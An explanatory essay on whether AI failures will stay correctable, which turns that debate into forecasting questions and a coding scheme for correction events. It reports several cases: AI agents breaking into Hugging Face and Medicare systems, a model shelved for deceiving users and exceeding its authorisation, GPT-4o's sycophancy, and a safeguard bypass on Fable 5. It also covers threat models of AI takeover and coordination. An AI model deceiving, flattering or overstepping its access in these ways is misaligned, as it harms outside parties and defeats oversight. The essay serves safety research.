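# Turning claims about AI correctability into forecasting questions and indicator dashboards

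## The claim that AI mistakes may leave no second chance

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. So far, developers have handled alignment failures much as they handle other software faults. After they release a system, users or testers find a problem, and the developer fixes it, restricts the system, or rolls back to an earlier version. Researchers disagree about whether this method will keep working as AI grows more capable. Some think that past a certain level of capability, a single failure could leave humanity unable to correct that mistake or any later one. Others expect many smaller failures first, with time to learn from them.

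### The "first critical try"

The best-known wording of the pessimistic claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In 2022 he published a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone, usually known as the "list of lethalities", and MIRI's site has a later edition. In the third item, he argues that people need to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running a system with a dangerous level of intelligence, because a misaligned system at that level would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. One example of a dangerous system, in his view, is one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

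Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. He writes that researchers would work out which ideas hold up if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks they will get neither, because hardware and know-how spread. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for how a single project should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), raises a milder version of the worry. It says developers may be unable to solve alignment by trial and error, because losing control over AI more powerful than people would be irreversible.

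Yudkowsky also grants that people can gather plenty of information from weaker systems beforehand. The dispute is over how much that information is worth. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to the list, alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second.

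In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined the phrase more carefully. He points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water makes a critical try at the assumption that it isn't poisoned, and would learn nothing from being wrong. Nobody worries about this, because the assumption is almost certainly true. The lack of a retry is frightening only when failure is reasonably likely. People also sometimes get very hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one. And they can learn from AI failures that fall short of catastrophe. For example, a developer might catch a system attempting a takeover and study how it went about it. Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry is a further claim that needs its own defence, that lower-stakes practice with AI cannot teach people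 enough.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith places the critical try at the point when AIs first gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Until then people are safe from a takeover because the AIs would fail, but afterward they are safe only if the AIs do not try. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage, which leave people different amounts of room to correct a mistake.

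| Advantage | What AIs could do | Room left for correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from any other AI agent | None once that agent makes its attempt; every repair has to come earlier |
| Coordination | A set of agents could take over by acting together, and they are able to coordinate | Some, if people can watch or cut the channels through which the agents would coordinate |
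| Short-term correlation | Agents seeking power separately, but within a short period, would disempower humanity | Little: people may notice the early cases and still lack time to act before the rest |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a long period | The most: people can contain one case before the next begins |

Most people picture the unilateral kind, and Carlsmith thinks it is worth trying to prevent entirely, by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any single agent. But defending against a superintelligent hacker (one far beyond human ability) might take a superintelligent defender, and overseeing an agent whose work nobody understands might take another agent. The more people rely on AIs for defense and oversight, the closer those AIs come to jointly holding a coordination advantage.

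AI agents could fail at around the same time without planning it together. A war or a natural disaster could make a grab for power more promising for many agents at once, and one agent's visible attempt could prompt others to join. The time between failures matters a good deal. If a second agent escapes from its developer and starts copying itself onto servers abroad six months after the first, people have had half a year to deal with the first. If the gap is a few days, they have to deal with both at once.

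Carlsmith makes two points that make this harder to forecast. An AI's chance of succeeding at a takeover may rise gradually from one system to the next, so there may be no particular day on which AI gains the advantage. People also may not know when a critical try is under way.

### Does gradual progress give more than one chance?

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the claim for a wider public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They set out the argument most fully in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement. They use "Before" for the period when an AI lacks the power to kill everyone or to resist having its goals changed, and "After" for the period when a superintelligence has that power. They argue that alignment has to hold After, but researchers can test it only Before.

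The computer scientist and alignment researcher Boaz Barak replied in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that the division is far too sharp. He argues that AI capabilities have grown fast but continuously, and that different skills pass the human level at different times, so he expects no single moment of transition. As AI improves, the people using it also get better at defending themselves and at researching how to control it. He therefore expects increasingly severe accidents and harms well before any system could wipe out humanity. If people fail anyway, Barak thinks, they will have "had many shots and missed them all". *Continuity Assumptions* adds that gradual progress produces intermediate systems, including some that attempt deception and are bad at it, which researchers could catch and examine. Other critics say "last try" would be a better name, since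 a long series of weaker general systems would precede the fatal one.

One commenter replied to Barak's post that people observe their failures and learn from them in the Before case, while in the After case "failure kills the observer". Moving smoothly from Before to After does not remove the need for lessons to carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a proposal to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country. Making Bob mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job. Barak answers that the real sequence would have many Bobs, each with more responsibility than the last, and some would be actual mayors. He finds it very unlikely that all of them would hide their intentions perfectly while still bungling other work.

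The reply is logically correct. Even gradual progress can reach a point past which nobody recovers, and Barak himself agrees that if AI models deeply built into the economy all turned malicious at once, the damage could reach extinction. But the reply does not show that lessons from earlier failures will not apply to later ones. As another commenter put it, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The reviewer's side in the thread under *Contra Collier on IABIED* argues that gradual progress is a strong reason to think humanity might be fine, but not a guarantee. The factual disagreement is therefore over whether visible failures will come first and how closely the survivable ones will resemble the fatal one.

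Survivable AI failures are certainly already happening. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

### Four links in a correction

A warning helps only if people act on it. Correctability is people's ability to notice a fault in an AI system, decide to act, and undo or repair it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop from cybernetics and control theory, which consists of sensing the surroundings, deciding what to do next, and intervening. Learning, which applies the lesson of one fault to the next system, is a fourth step, and any of the four can fail while the others work.

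People fail to notice a problem in time when their measurements are distorted or too coarse, or reveal it only after the harm. Unlike a faulty bridge or boiler, a faulty AI system may behave well because somebody is testing it.

Decision-making can fail even when all the evidence is available. Chin and colleagues list paralysis and rigidity among the causes. Barak concedes that people might "explain away" a string of growing failures, and some of his commenters think people already do.

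An intervention can fail if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Restoring an earlier version works while the developer holds the only copies of the newer system and can do without it. It does not affect an agent already running on someone else's servers.

Learning is the easiest link to take for granted, because a repair can succeed without it. Yudkowsky warns that a problem suppressed by a first patch may return at a higher level of intelligence. One commenter similarly complained that developers make one-off patches without fixing the underlying problem.

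In these terms, the first critical try is the first occasion on which reversal, and therefore learning, becomes impossible. Barak's optimism rests mainly on people noticing faults. The two sides can draw different conclusions from the same repaired fault because it shows only that the three links held on that occasion, at that level of capability. The links can also break without an AI takeover. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that AI far below superintelligence can already reduce people's control.

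### Why the claim resists forecasting

A forecasting question asks whether a stated event will happen by a stated date, and it includes a written test for deciding the answer. A forecasting platform, such as Metaculus, collects many people's probabilities on such questions, settles each question when its date arrives, and scores the forecasters for accuracy. An indicator is a quantity that people record regularly because its movement gives evidence about something harder to observe, as unemployment figures do for the health of an economy.

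Now suppose a platform asks, "Will an AI failure permanently end human control by 2040?" If the answer is no, the platform closes the question and hands out scores. If the answer is yes, there is probably no platform, or none with the freedom to say so. This does more damage than leaving a gap in the records. Let a forecaster believe that the event has probability *q*, and report *p*. A common scoring formula charges (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not, so the forecaster expects to pay

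*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and pays least by reporting *p* = *q*, the honest figure. Take away everyone who could collect the charge after a catastrophe, and the first term disappears. What remains, (1 − *q*)*p*², is smallest at *p* = 0, whatever the forecaster believes. Somebody who thinks doom nearly certain does best by calling it impossible. A betting market has the same defect, because nobody collects on "yes".

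Waiting does not help much either, since a quiet record up to the threshold fits both views. For this reason, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains no "testable theory that can be falsified with data" (quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*). The complaint goes a little too far. Barak asked what evidence from current systems would shift the pessimists' expectations, and one participant in the comment thread under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gave a fairly definite answer. They wanted near-zero failure on safety tests within the models' abilities, with almost no improper refusals, no deleted codebases and no lying in the models' written reasoning. Failing that, they would accept a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Either result would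 substantially change their expectations, though probably not their overall verdict. Forecasters could write questions about both results.

Forecasters cannot score the decisive event, so they ask about earlier events that can stand in for it. To choose these questions well, they look for signposts, which are observable events or trends that should change a person's belief about whether mistakes will stay correctable. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* gives a few. If developers struggle to stop models from deceiving people or gaming the measures used to train them, that is evidence that alignment is hard, while finding remedies that keep working as models grow is evidence that it is easier. Barak also emphasizes which alignment methods scale.

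Every such proxy is limited because success with small mistakes may not carry over to large ones. Yudkowsky and Soares make a comparison with Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for two centuries but would have misdirected a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only advance warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Yudkowsky's list gives the reason to expect something similar with AI. The option to overpower the operators may first appear only in systems that could really do it, in which case no safe system would show how an AI behaves once it has that option.

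One of Barak's commenters turned this into a case that forecasters can reason about. Suppose deceptive AI systems can reliably hide their aims above capability level X, but AIs can take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers can then catch and study deceptive systems only below X, while their remedies have to work all the way up to Y. The systems they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that hide badly. In this case, the number of deceptive models that developers catch and repair would rise for a while and then fall towards zero as models passed X, which is the same decline we would see if the repairs had worked.

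## Defining a correction event from recent model rollbacks

A correction event is a documented case in which people found a fault in an AI system and then reverted, restricted, repaired or withdrew the system. To use these events as evidence, forecasters have to count them, and two people counting from the same documents should reach the same number. The definition leaves unclear whether to count a fix that reaches only some users, a fix that a government forced on the developer, or a correction to a model that the developer never released. All of these things happened between April 2025 and December 2026. A practical way to tighten the definition is to try it on those cases and write a rule wherever two coders (people who read the documents and classify each case) could reasonably disagree.

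Coders can start from an existing list of actions. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts what a developer can do to a model after release into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its capabilities, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. The paper's table omits rollback, so a record of corrections has to add it. Four codes are enough: rollback, restriction, retraining and withdrawal. Restriction covers any change to who can use the model or what it will do that leaves the model itself unchanged, including filters and new standing instructions.

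### GPT-4o: a rollback with a full timeline

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one rollback in unusual detail. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished on Friday. The new version was much more sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

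OpenAI's update passed every formal check before release, but none of them tested for sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers did say the model "felt" slightly off, though several were thinking more about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI launched the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

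Even here, coders could disagree on the dates. OpenAI refers to "the April 25th model update", but some people had it on 24 April. The simplest rule is to date the release to the first day anyone outside the developer could use the system. Detection is harder to date because testers were uneasy before the launch. Using the testers' date would mean the company noticed the fault before release and took days to act, while using Sunday would mean it noticed within three days and acted the same night. Both are worth recording, so the detection date should be the day someone able to act identified the fault, and earlier warnings should go in a separate note.

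Whether a fault counts as having recurred depends on how the coder words it. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, so "GPT-4o flatters its users" may well also describe the older version that the rollback restored. "The April update made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic" describes a fault that the rollback removed. Coders should therefore write down the fault before they look at how the case ended.

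When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some of them strongly attached to the old model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. This was the reversal of a product decision rather than a rollback, because GPT-5 remained the default and OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o to repair a fault. The episode is still relevant to O'Brien and colleagues' concern that withdrawing a model gets harder as more people come to depend on it. They note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, before many people depended on either.

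### Grok: an announced fix and a measured one

In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were getting its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account that acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix. Coders should be wary of such a statement because Grok's account posts the chatbot's output, so it does not establish that anyone at xAI, the company behind Grok, had decided anything.

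The company's own steps came later. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) describes a first limit on image generation in the second week of January. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked all users from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) links the measures to the global backlash.

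AI Forensics, an outside research group, had found that about half of a sample of 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December showed people in minimal attire. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. Because that measurement overlaps with the announcement of 14 January, the earlier limit probably accounts for much of the drop. The group also found that Grok's separate app and website would still produce pictures that were far more explicit, including full nudity.

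Reporters got a similar result. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how, after the announcement, nine of its journalists uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked the chatbot for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. Reuters could not tell whether a change to the model, a change of policy or chance had caused the drop. If the prompts are treated as independent trials, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests.

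A coder who relied on the announcement would record a complete fix, while one who relied on Reuters would record a failure. Both would be partly right, because the company had changed one product much more than another. Under the resulting rule, each product where people could encounter the fault gets its own line, and a restriction is credited only when a published test shows a large drop. By that rule, the fix worked on X, but the January tests do not show that it worked in the app.

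As of its mid-October 2026 update, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had not yet decided whether X had broken the law. It reported that the company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, had restricted images of real people in revealing attire on the standalone service too in January, and had since blocked UK users from making pornographic images there. The January restriction is hard to reconcile with the Reuters results, because some of the reporters were in Britain, so coders would need a later retest before changing the entry for the app. Ofcom also got X to close a gap in its age checks, but that was a website fault and does not belong in a record of AI corrections.

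The European Commission's investigation began on 26 January and was also still open in early December. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had filed three annual risk reports on its service without assessing Grok in any of them. In this case, the field that records who noticed the fault would list users, researchers and journalists.

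### Claude Fable 5: a withdrawal the developer disputed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, at 5:21pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and cites a US official who confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

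The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass of this kind should not trigger the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It later found that several weaker models could spot the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding.

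*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement in a letter dated 30 June. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

A forced correction like this one counts as a correction event, although one could reasonably exclude it because the developer thought the fault trivial and the government may have overreacted. Correctability includes the ability to decide and intervene, and this case is strong evidence about both because an authority ordered a widely used model offline and the developer complied the same day. Coders cannot settle from press reports whether the bypass was dangerous, but they can record that Anthropic agreed the technique worked, disputed its importance and blocked it. The entry has to name both the party that made the decision and the party that carried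 it out, so that anyone who wants only voluntary corrections can filter for them.

Coders could also make two mistakes with this case. The first is to record separate events for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when the fault lay in Fable 5's safeguards and Mythos 5 went offline only because the order named both. The second is to get the dates wrong. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) corrects the site's earlier report that Fable 5 had come back on 18 June, but still lists a six-day shutdown. The shutdown lasted 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. Coders should take dates from the developer or the authority wherever either has published them.

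### Faults in models before release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor.

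This was a correction in the ordinary sense, since people found a fault and acted on it. It may even be the most important kind, because if Yudkowsky is right that some failures allow no retry, useful corrections of those failures have to come before release. There are still good reasons to leave such holds out of the main count. A hold does not show whether a company can undo something that people already rely on. Outsiders learn of holds only when a company or a leak reveals them, so a higher count might only mean that companies had become more open. Ordinary delays would also dominate the count, including ones that few people would class with the GPT-4o rollback. For example, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of the earlier GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, then launched it on 3 September.

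Pre-release holds therefore go on a separate list, and coders need to track what happens after each one. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will build later GPT-6 versions on the same base model, the model as it was before the final training that shapes its behaviour. The same fault could then reappear in a model with another name, and coders who search only for "GPT-6.1 Astra" would miss it.

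A system can still affect outsiders before its release, however. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the breach was noticed only in August. Engadget lists it among the cases in which OpenAI's agents got into other people's systems, as they did at Hugging Face in July. A main count limited to products on sale would exclude the Medicare breach, even though it is closer to the failures that pessimists fear than a flattering chatbot is. A better criterion is whether people outside the developer could use the system or whether it had affected a named outside party. Reports that GPT-6.1 Astra used external tools without permission during tests do not meet this criterion, because they name no affected party.

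The Medicare case passes the test, but neither Reuters nor Engadget reports what OpenAI did about the agent. Coders working from those accounts should enter "undecided" in the action field and revisit it when OpenAI or the Australian authorities publish more. They should not infer a repair just because the company knew.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Every case so far involves a model that ran on its developer's computers or under its control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does, so anyone can download and run a copy. When OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in July 2025, chief executive Sam Altman gave as a reason that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", as reported in Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model* and PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next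 big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their framework because its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" on them.

Suppose the developer of an open-weight model finds a serious fault, deletes the download page and publishes a repaired version. Press reports would probably describe a withdrawal, but the old copies still work and nobody knows how many there are. Users have to install the repaired version themselves, and those who want the faulty behaviour have no reason to. Coders should enter "unknown" for the share of users covered, and should not count the case unless someone shows that most users moved to the new version. If a company that hosts the model for its own customers switches it off, that is a separate correction covering only those customers. The same rules apply when someone steals the weights of a closed model.

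### What to record

The rules above amount to eleven fields. Two of the fuller cases show how coders would fill them in.

| Field | Rule | GPT-4o update | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | One line for each product through which people could meet the fault | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Fable 5 (not Mythos 5) |
| Fault | One sentence, written before looking at the outcome, with any dispute | Update made the model markedly more sycophantic; OpenAI agrees | Prompting technique got past cyber safeguards; Anthropic disputes the danger |
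| Who noticed | Developer, users, researchers, journalists or an authority | OpenAI, from usage signals and user feedback | Amazon researchers |
| Who acted | The party that decided, then the party that carried it out | OpenAI for both | US Commerce Department, then Anthropic |
| Action | Rollback, restriction, retraining or withdrawal, in order | Restriction, then rollback | Withdrawal, then restriction |
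| Share of users covered | All, most, some or unknown | All | All |
| Recurrence | Persisted, returned, absent or unknown, 90 days after completion | Unknown from OpenAI's post, which dates from days after the rollback | Unknown; Anthropic reports over 99% of attempts blocked |
| Release | First day anyone outside could use it | 24 April 2025 | 9 June 2026 |
| Detection | Day someone able to act identified the fault | 27 April | By 12 June |
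| Decision | Day the deciding party chose the main action | 28 April | 12 June |
| Completion | Day the action had reached every user it was meant to reach | About 29 April | 12 June |

The new classifier counts as a restriction, even though Anthropic had to train it, because it screens requests to Fable 5 and leaves the model unchanged. Fable 5's return on 1 July belongs in a note, because entering it in the completion field would make a same-day shutdown look as if it took 19 days.

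### Three definitions

Coders could use a narrow, middle or broad definition of a correction event. The narrow definition counts only cases in which a developer, without being ordered to, rolls back or withdraws a released system for all users because of a fault it admits. The middle definition counts action on a system in use, whoever decided on it, if the action worked for most of the product's users. The broad definition counts any documented case in which someone held back, changed, restricted, withdrew or restored an AI product because of a complaint or a suspected fault.

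| Case | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o sycophancy update, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o's removal and return, August 2025 | No | No: OpenAI corrected no fault | Yes |
| Grok on X, January 2026 | No | Yes: measured drop | Yes |
| Grok's app and website, January 2026 | No | No: testers still found the fault | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | No | Yes: forced | Yes |
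| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No | No: never in use | Yes |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare files, June–August 2026 | No | Undecided: no action reported | Undecided |
| Open weights taken down after release (hypothetical) | No | No: copies remain | Yes |

The narrow definition is the easiest to apply, but it excludes Fable 5, the clearest case of a government making a developer switch off a model. It also excludes targeted fixes, which are often the sensible response. Under the broad definition, nearly everything counts, including a company's decision to bring back a popular product, so the count would mostly follow the volume of AI news. The middle definition covers the cases in which people had to undo something, and it is the most useful for judging correctability. It is also the hardest to apply, because coders need evidence that a fix worked. Its full wording follows.

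A **correction event** is a case that meets four conditions. First, people outside the developer could use the AI system, or the system had affected a named outside party. Second, a dated document describes a fault, meaning a specific behaviour of the system that the developer, an authority or an outside tester judged unacceptable. Third, the developer or a party with power over it rolled back, restricted, retrained or withdrew the system because of that fault; an announcement alone is not enough. Fourth, the action reached at least half of the product's users. A completed rollback or withdrawal needs no further proof, but a restriction or retraining counts only if a published test, by the developer or anyone else, shows the fault at no more than half its earlier rate. Each fault in a product counts as one event, however many steps the repair took. Any condition that the documents do not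 settle is marked "undecided".

The two thresholds of one half are judgment calls, but they clearly separate the Grok cases. The share of revealing images on X fell by more than four-fifths, while compliance in the Reuters tests fell by less than a fifth and had no baseline from before the fix. A recurrence does not cancel an event, because people did make the correction, but it stays in the record so that readers can see how long the repair lasted. The record excludes companies' claims about what they could roll back, because the definition covers only what people did.

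### Measuring whether two coders agree

The wording is only good if people who did not write it apply it alike. The usual check is to have two coders classify the same cases separately and compare the results. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two people who guessed would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

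κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned verdicts at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose Ana and Ben each read 20 cases and answer yes or no to whether each is a correction event.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
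|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: yes** | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| **Ana: no** | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| **Total** | 10 | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 15 cases, so *p*ₒ = 0.75. Ana says yes 55% of the time and Ben 50%, so by chance they would both say yes in 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 of cases and both say no in 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225. That makes *p*ₑ = 0.50, and

κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

Landis and Koch (1977) labelled kappa values between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", but admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary. A kappa of 0.50 is too low for a definition that will settle forecasts, because Ana and Ben would still disagree on a quarter of the cases.

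Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose two coders read 40 news reports. They agree that 37 are not correction events and that one is, and they disagree on the other two, with each coder saying yes to one. They agree 95% of the time, but because each says yes only twice, chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, and kappa is about 0.47. Kappa is therefore less misleading than raw agreement for a record drawn from a wide search of AI news, where most reports will not qualify.

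Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. The standard error in the 20-case example is about 0.19, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Narrowing that to within 0.1 either way would take around 300 cases at the same rate of agreement, more than anyone is likely to have for a while. Ana and Ben will learn more from their five disagreements than from the coefficient. If the three cases that only Ana accepted are all pre-release holds, the "in use" condition needs clearer wording, and if the two that only Ben accepted are restrictions without a test, the "effect" condition does. After rewording, they should code fresh cases, since they will already have discussed the old ones. They should also calculate agreement separately for who acted and for the type of action, since kappa works just as well with more than two categories. For dates, the share of cases in which their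 answers fall within a day of each other is more informative.

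## Writing the question and its resolution criteria

A good definition lets coders agree about past corrections, but forecasters also need a question about the future that somebody can settle just as reliably. They usually start with a claim such as "we will be able to fix AI mistakes". Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking whether a genuine clairvoyant could look ahead and say definitively whether the event happened, a test they credit to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. A clairvoyant could not do this for the claim about AI mistakes, because they would have to ask which mistakes, how quickly and for whom. Metaculus lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" among the questions that do poorly on the test, and advises writers to replace such questions with several specific ones.

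### From the claim to a question

The writer first chooses an event. It is better to ask whether the developer corrects one particular fault in time than to count corrections, because a year with many corrections may simply be a year with many faults. Using the first major fault of the year stops anyone from choosing a convenient one.

The threshold here is a number of days. In April 2025, OpenAI took about two days to finish the rollback after noticing GPT-4o's flattery. Grok's images of undressed people had been circulating for about two weeks or more when X announced its block. A 14-day limit leaves real doubt about the answer, while a limit of one day or one year would leave very little.

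The population is the set of companies or models that the question covers. The writer should name them, because a phrase like "leading AI labs" invites disputes about which companies count. Names can change, as when xAI became SpaceXAI during 2026, so the fine print also has to cover successors.

Metaculus asks for absolute dates in a question's time window, because people may read the question years after it was written. The opening date matters as much as the closing date. Metaculus once ran a question on whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The feature already existed when the question opened, so Metaculus had to resolve the question as ambiguous. "Will a developer ever roll back a model?" would have the same defect, because developers have already rolled back models.

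The writer then names a resolution source and decides whether the question is about what that source will publish or about what really happened. According to Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, the platform assumes the latter unless the author stresses otherwise. Anyone asking about corrections wants to know what really happened, so a developer's announcement is a convenient source but not a final one, and the question needs fallback sources.

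Some cases will still be unclear. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish the facts, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. Forecasts are not scored in either case. For example, RyanBeck (2023) asked when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would release an AI model. The question opened on 21 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He soon returned, and Metaculus annulled the question on 29 November, presumably because its premise no longer held. Careful writers say in advance when the platform should annul a question and give a default answer for other unclear cases they can foresee.

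Finally, the headline should match the scope of the criteria. "Will AI mistakes stay fixable in 2027?" is far broader than any test on five companies could support. A first full draft might read as follows.

> **Will the developer largely fix the first major fault of 2027 in a leading AI product within 14 days?** This question covers AI products that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or SpaceXAI offer to the public. A company that takes over one of the five developers counts in its place. The question resolves Yes if the developer corrects the first major fault of 2027 within 14 days of acknowledging it, and No otherwise. A major fault is a specific behaviour of a product that the developer publicly acknowledges as a fault, and that Reuters or the Associated Press reports, between January 1 and November 30, 2027 (UTC). The first major fault is the first to meet both conditions. If no fault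 qualifies, the platform annuls the question. The developer corrects a fault if it rolls back, restricts, retrains or withdraws the product because of that fault, and the action reaches at least half of the product's users. If anyone can download the model's weights, a correction counts only if a published estimate shows that at least half of its users have moved to the repaired version. A restriction or retraining counts only if a published test, by the developer or anyone else, shows that the fault had fallen to half its earlier rate or less by day 14. Dates come from the developer or, if it gives none, from Reuters, the Associated Press or another international news agency, in that order. If the documents available on January 31, 2028 do not settle whether a correction reached half of the users or reduced the fault enough, a council of three people decides by majority. None of them may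 work for, or hold shares in, a listed developer.

### Running the draft against three cases

If the window had covered the GPT-4o, Grok and Claude Fable 5 cases instead of 2027, the GPT-4o case would be easy to resolve. OpenAI finished the rollback five days after the first users received the update, so the answer is Yes whichever day counts as the acknowledgement.

The Grok case shows two problems with the draft. First, the clock starts when the developer acknowledges the fault. The earliest apology came from Grok's own account, which does not show that the company had acknowledged anything. If X's announcement of 14 January counts as the acknowledgement, the clock starts on the day of the fix and the correction looks instant, although people had been misusing the tool since late December. Any developer could get a Yes by keeping quiet until its repair was ready. An acknowledgement can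 still decide whether a fault qualifies, but the clock should start with the first news report. Second, the draft does not say how to resolve the question when a fault affects several products. The measured drop on X would support a Yes, but the tests on Grok's separate app would support a No.

The Fable 5 case shows another gap in the draft. Anthropic agreed that the bypass technique worked but denied that it justified a recall, so honest readers could disagree about whether it had acknowledged a fault. A government order should therefore also be enough for a fault to qualify. Anthropic kept the model offline for 19 days, but under the draft the question would still have resolved Yes if it had switched the model off for an hour and restored it unchanged.

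These repairs go into the second and third paragraphs of the criteria, and "within 14 days of acknowledging it" becomes "within 14 days":

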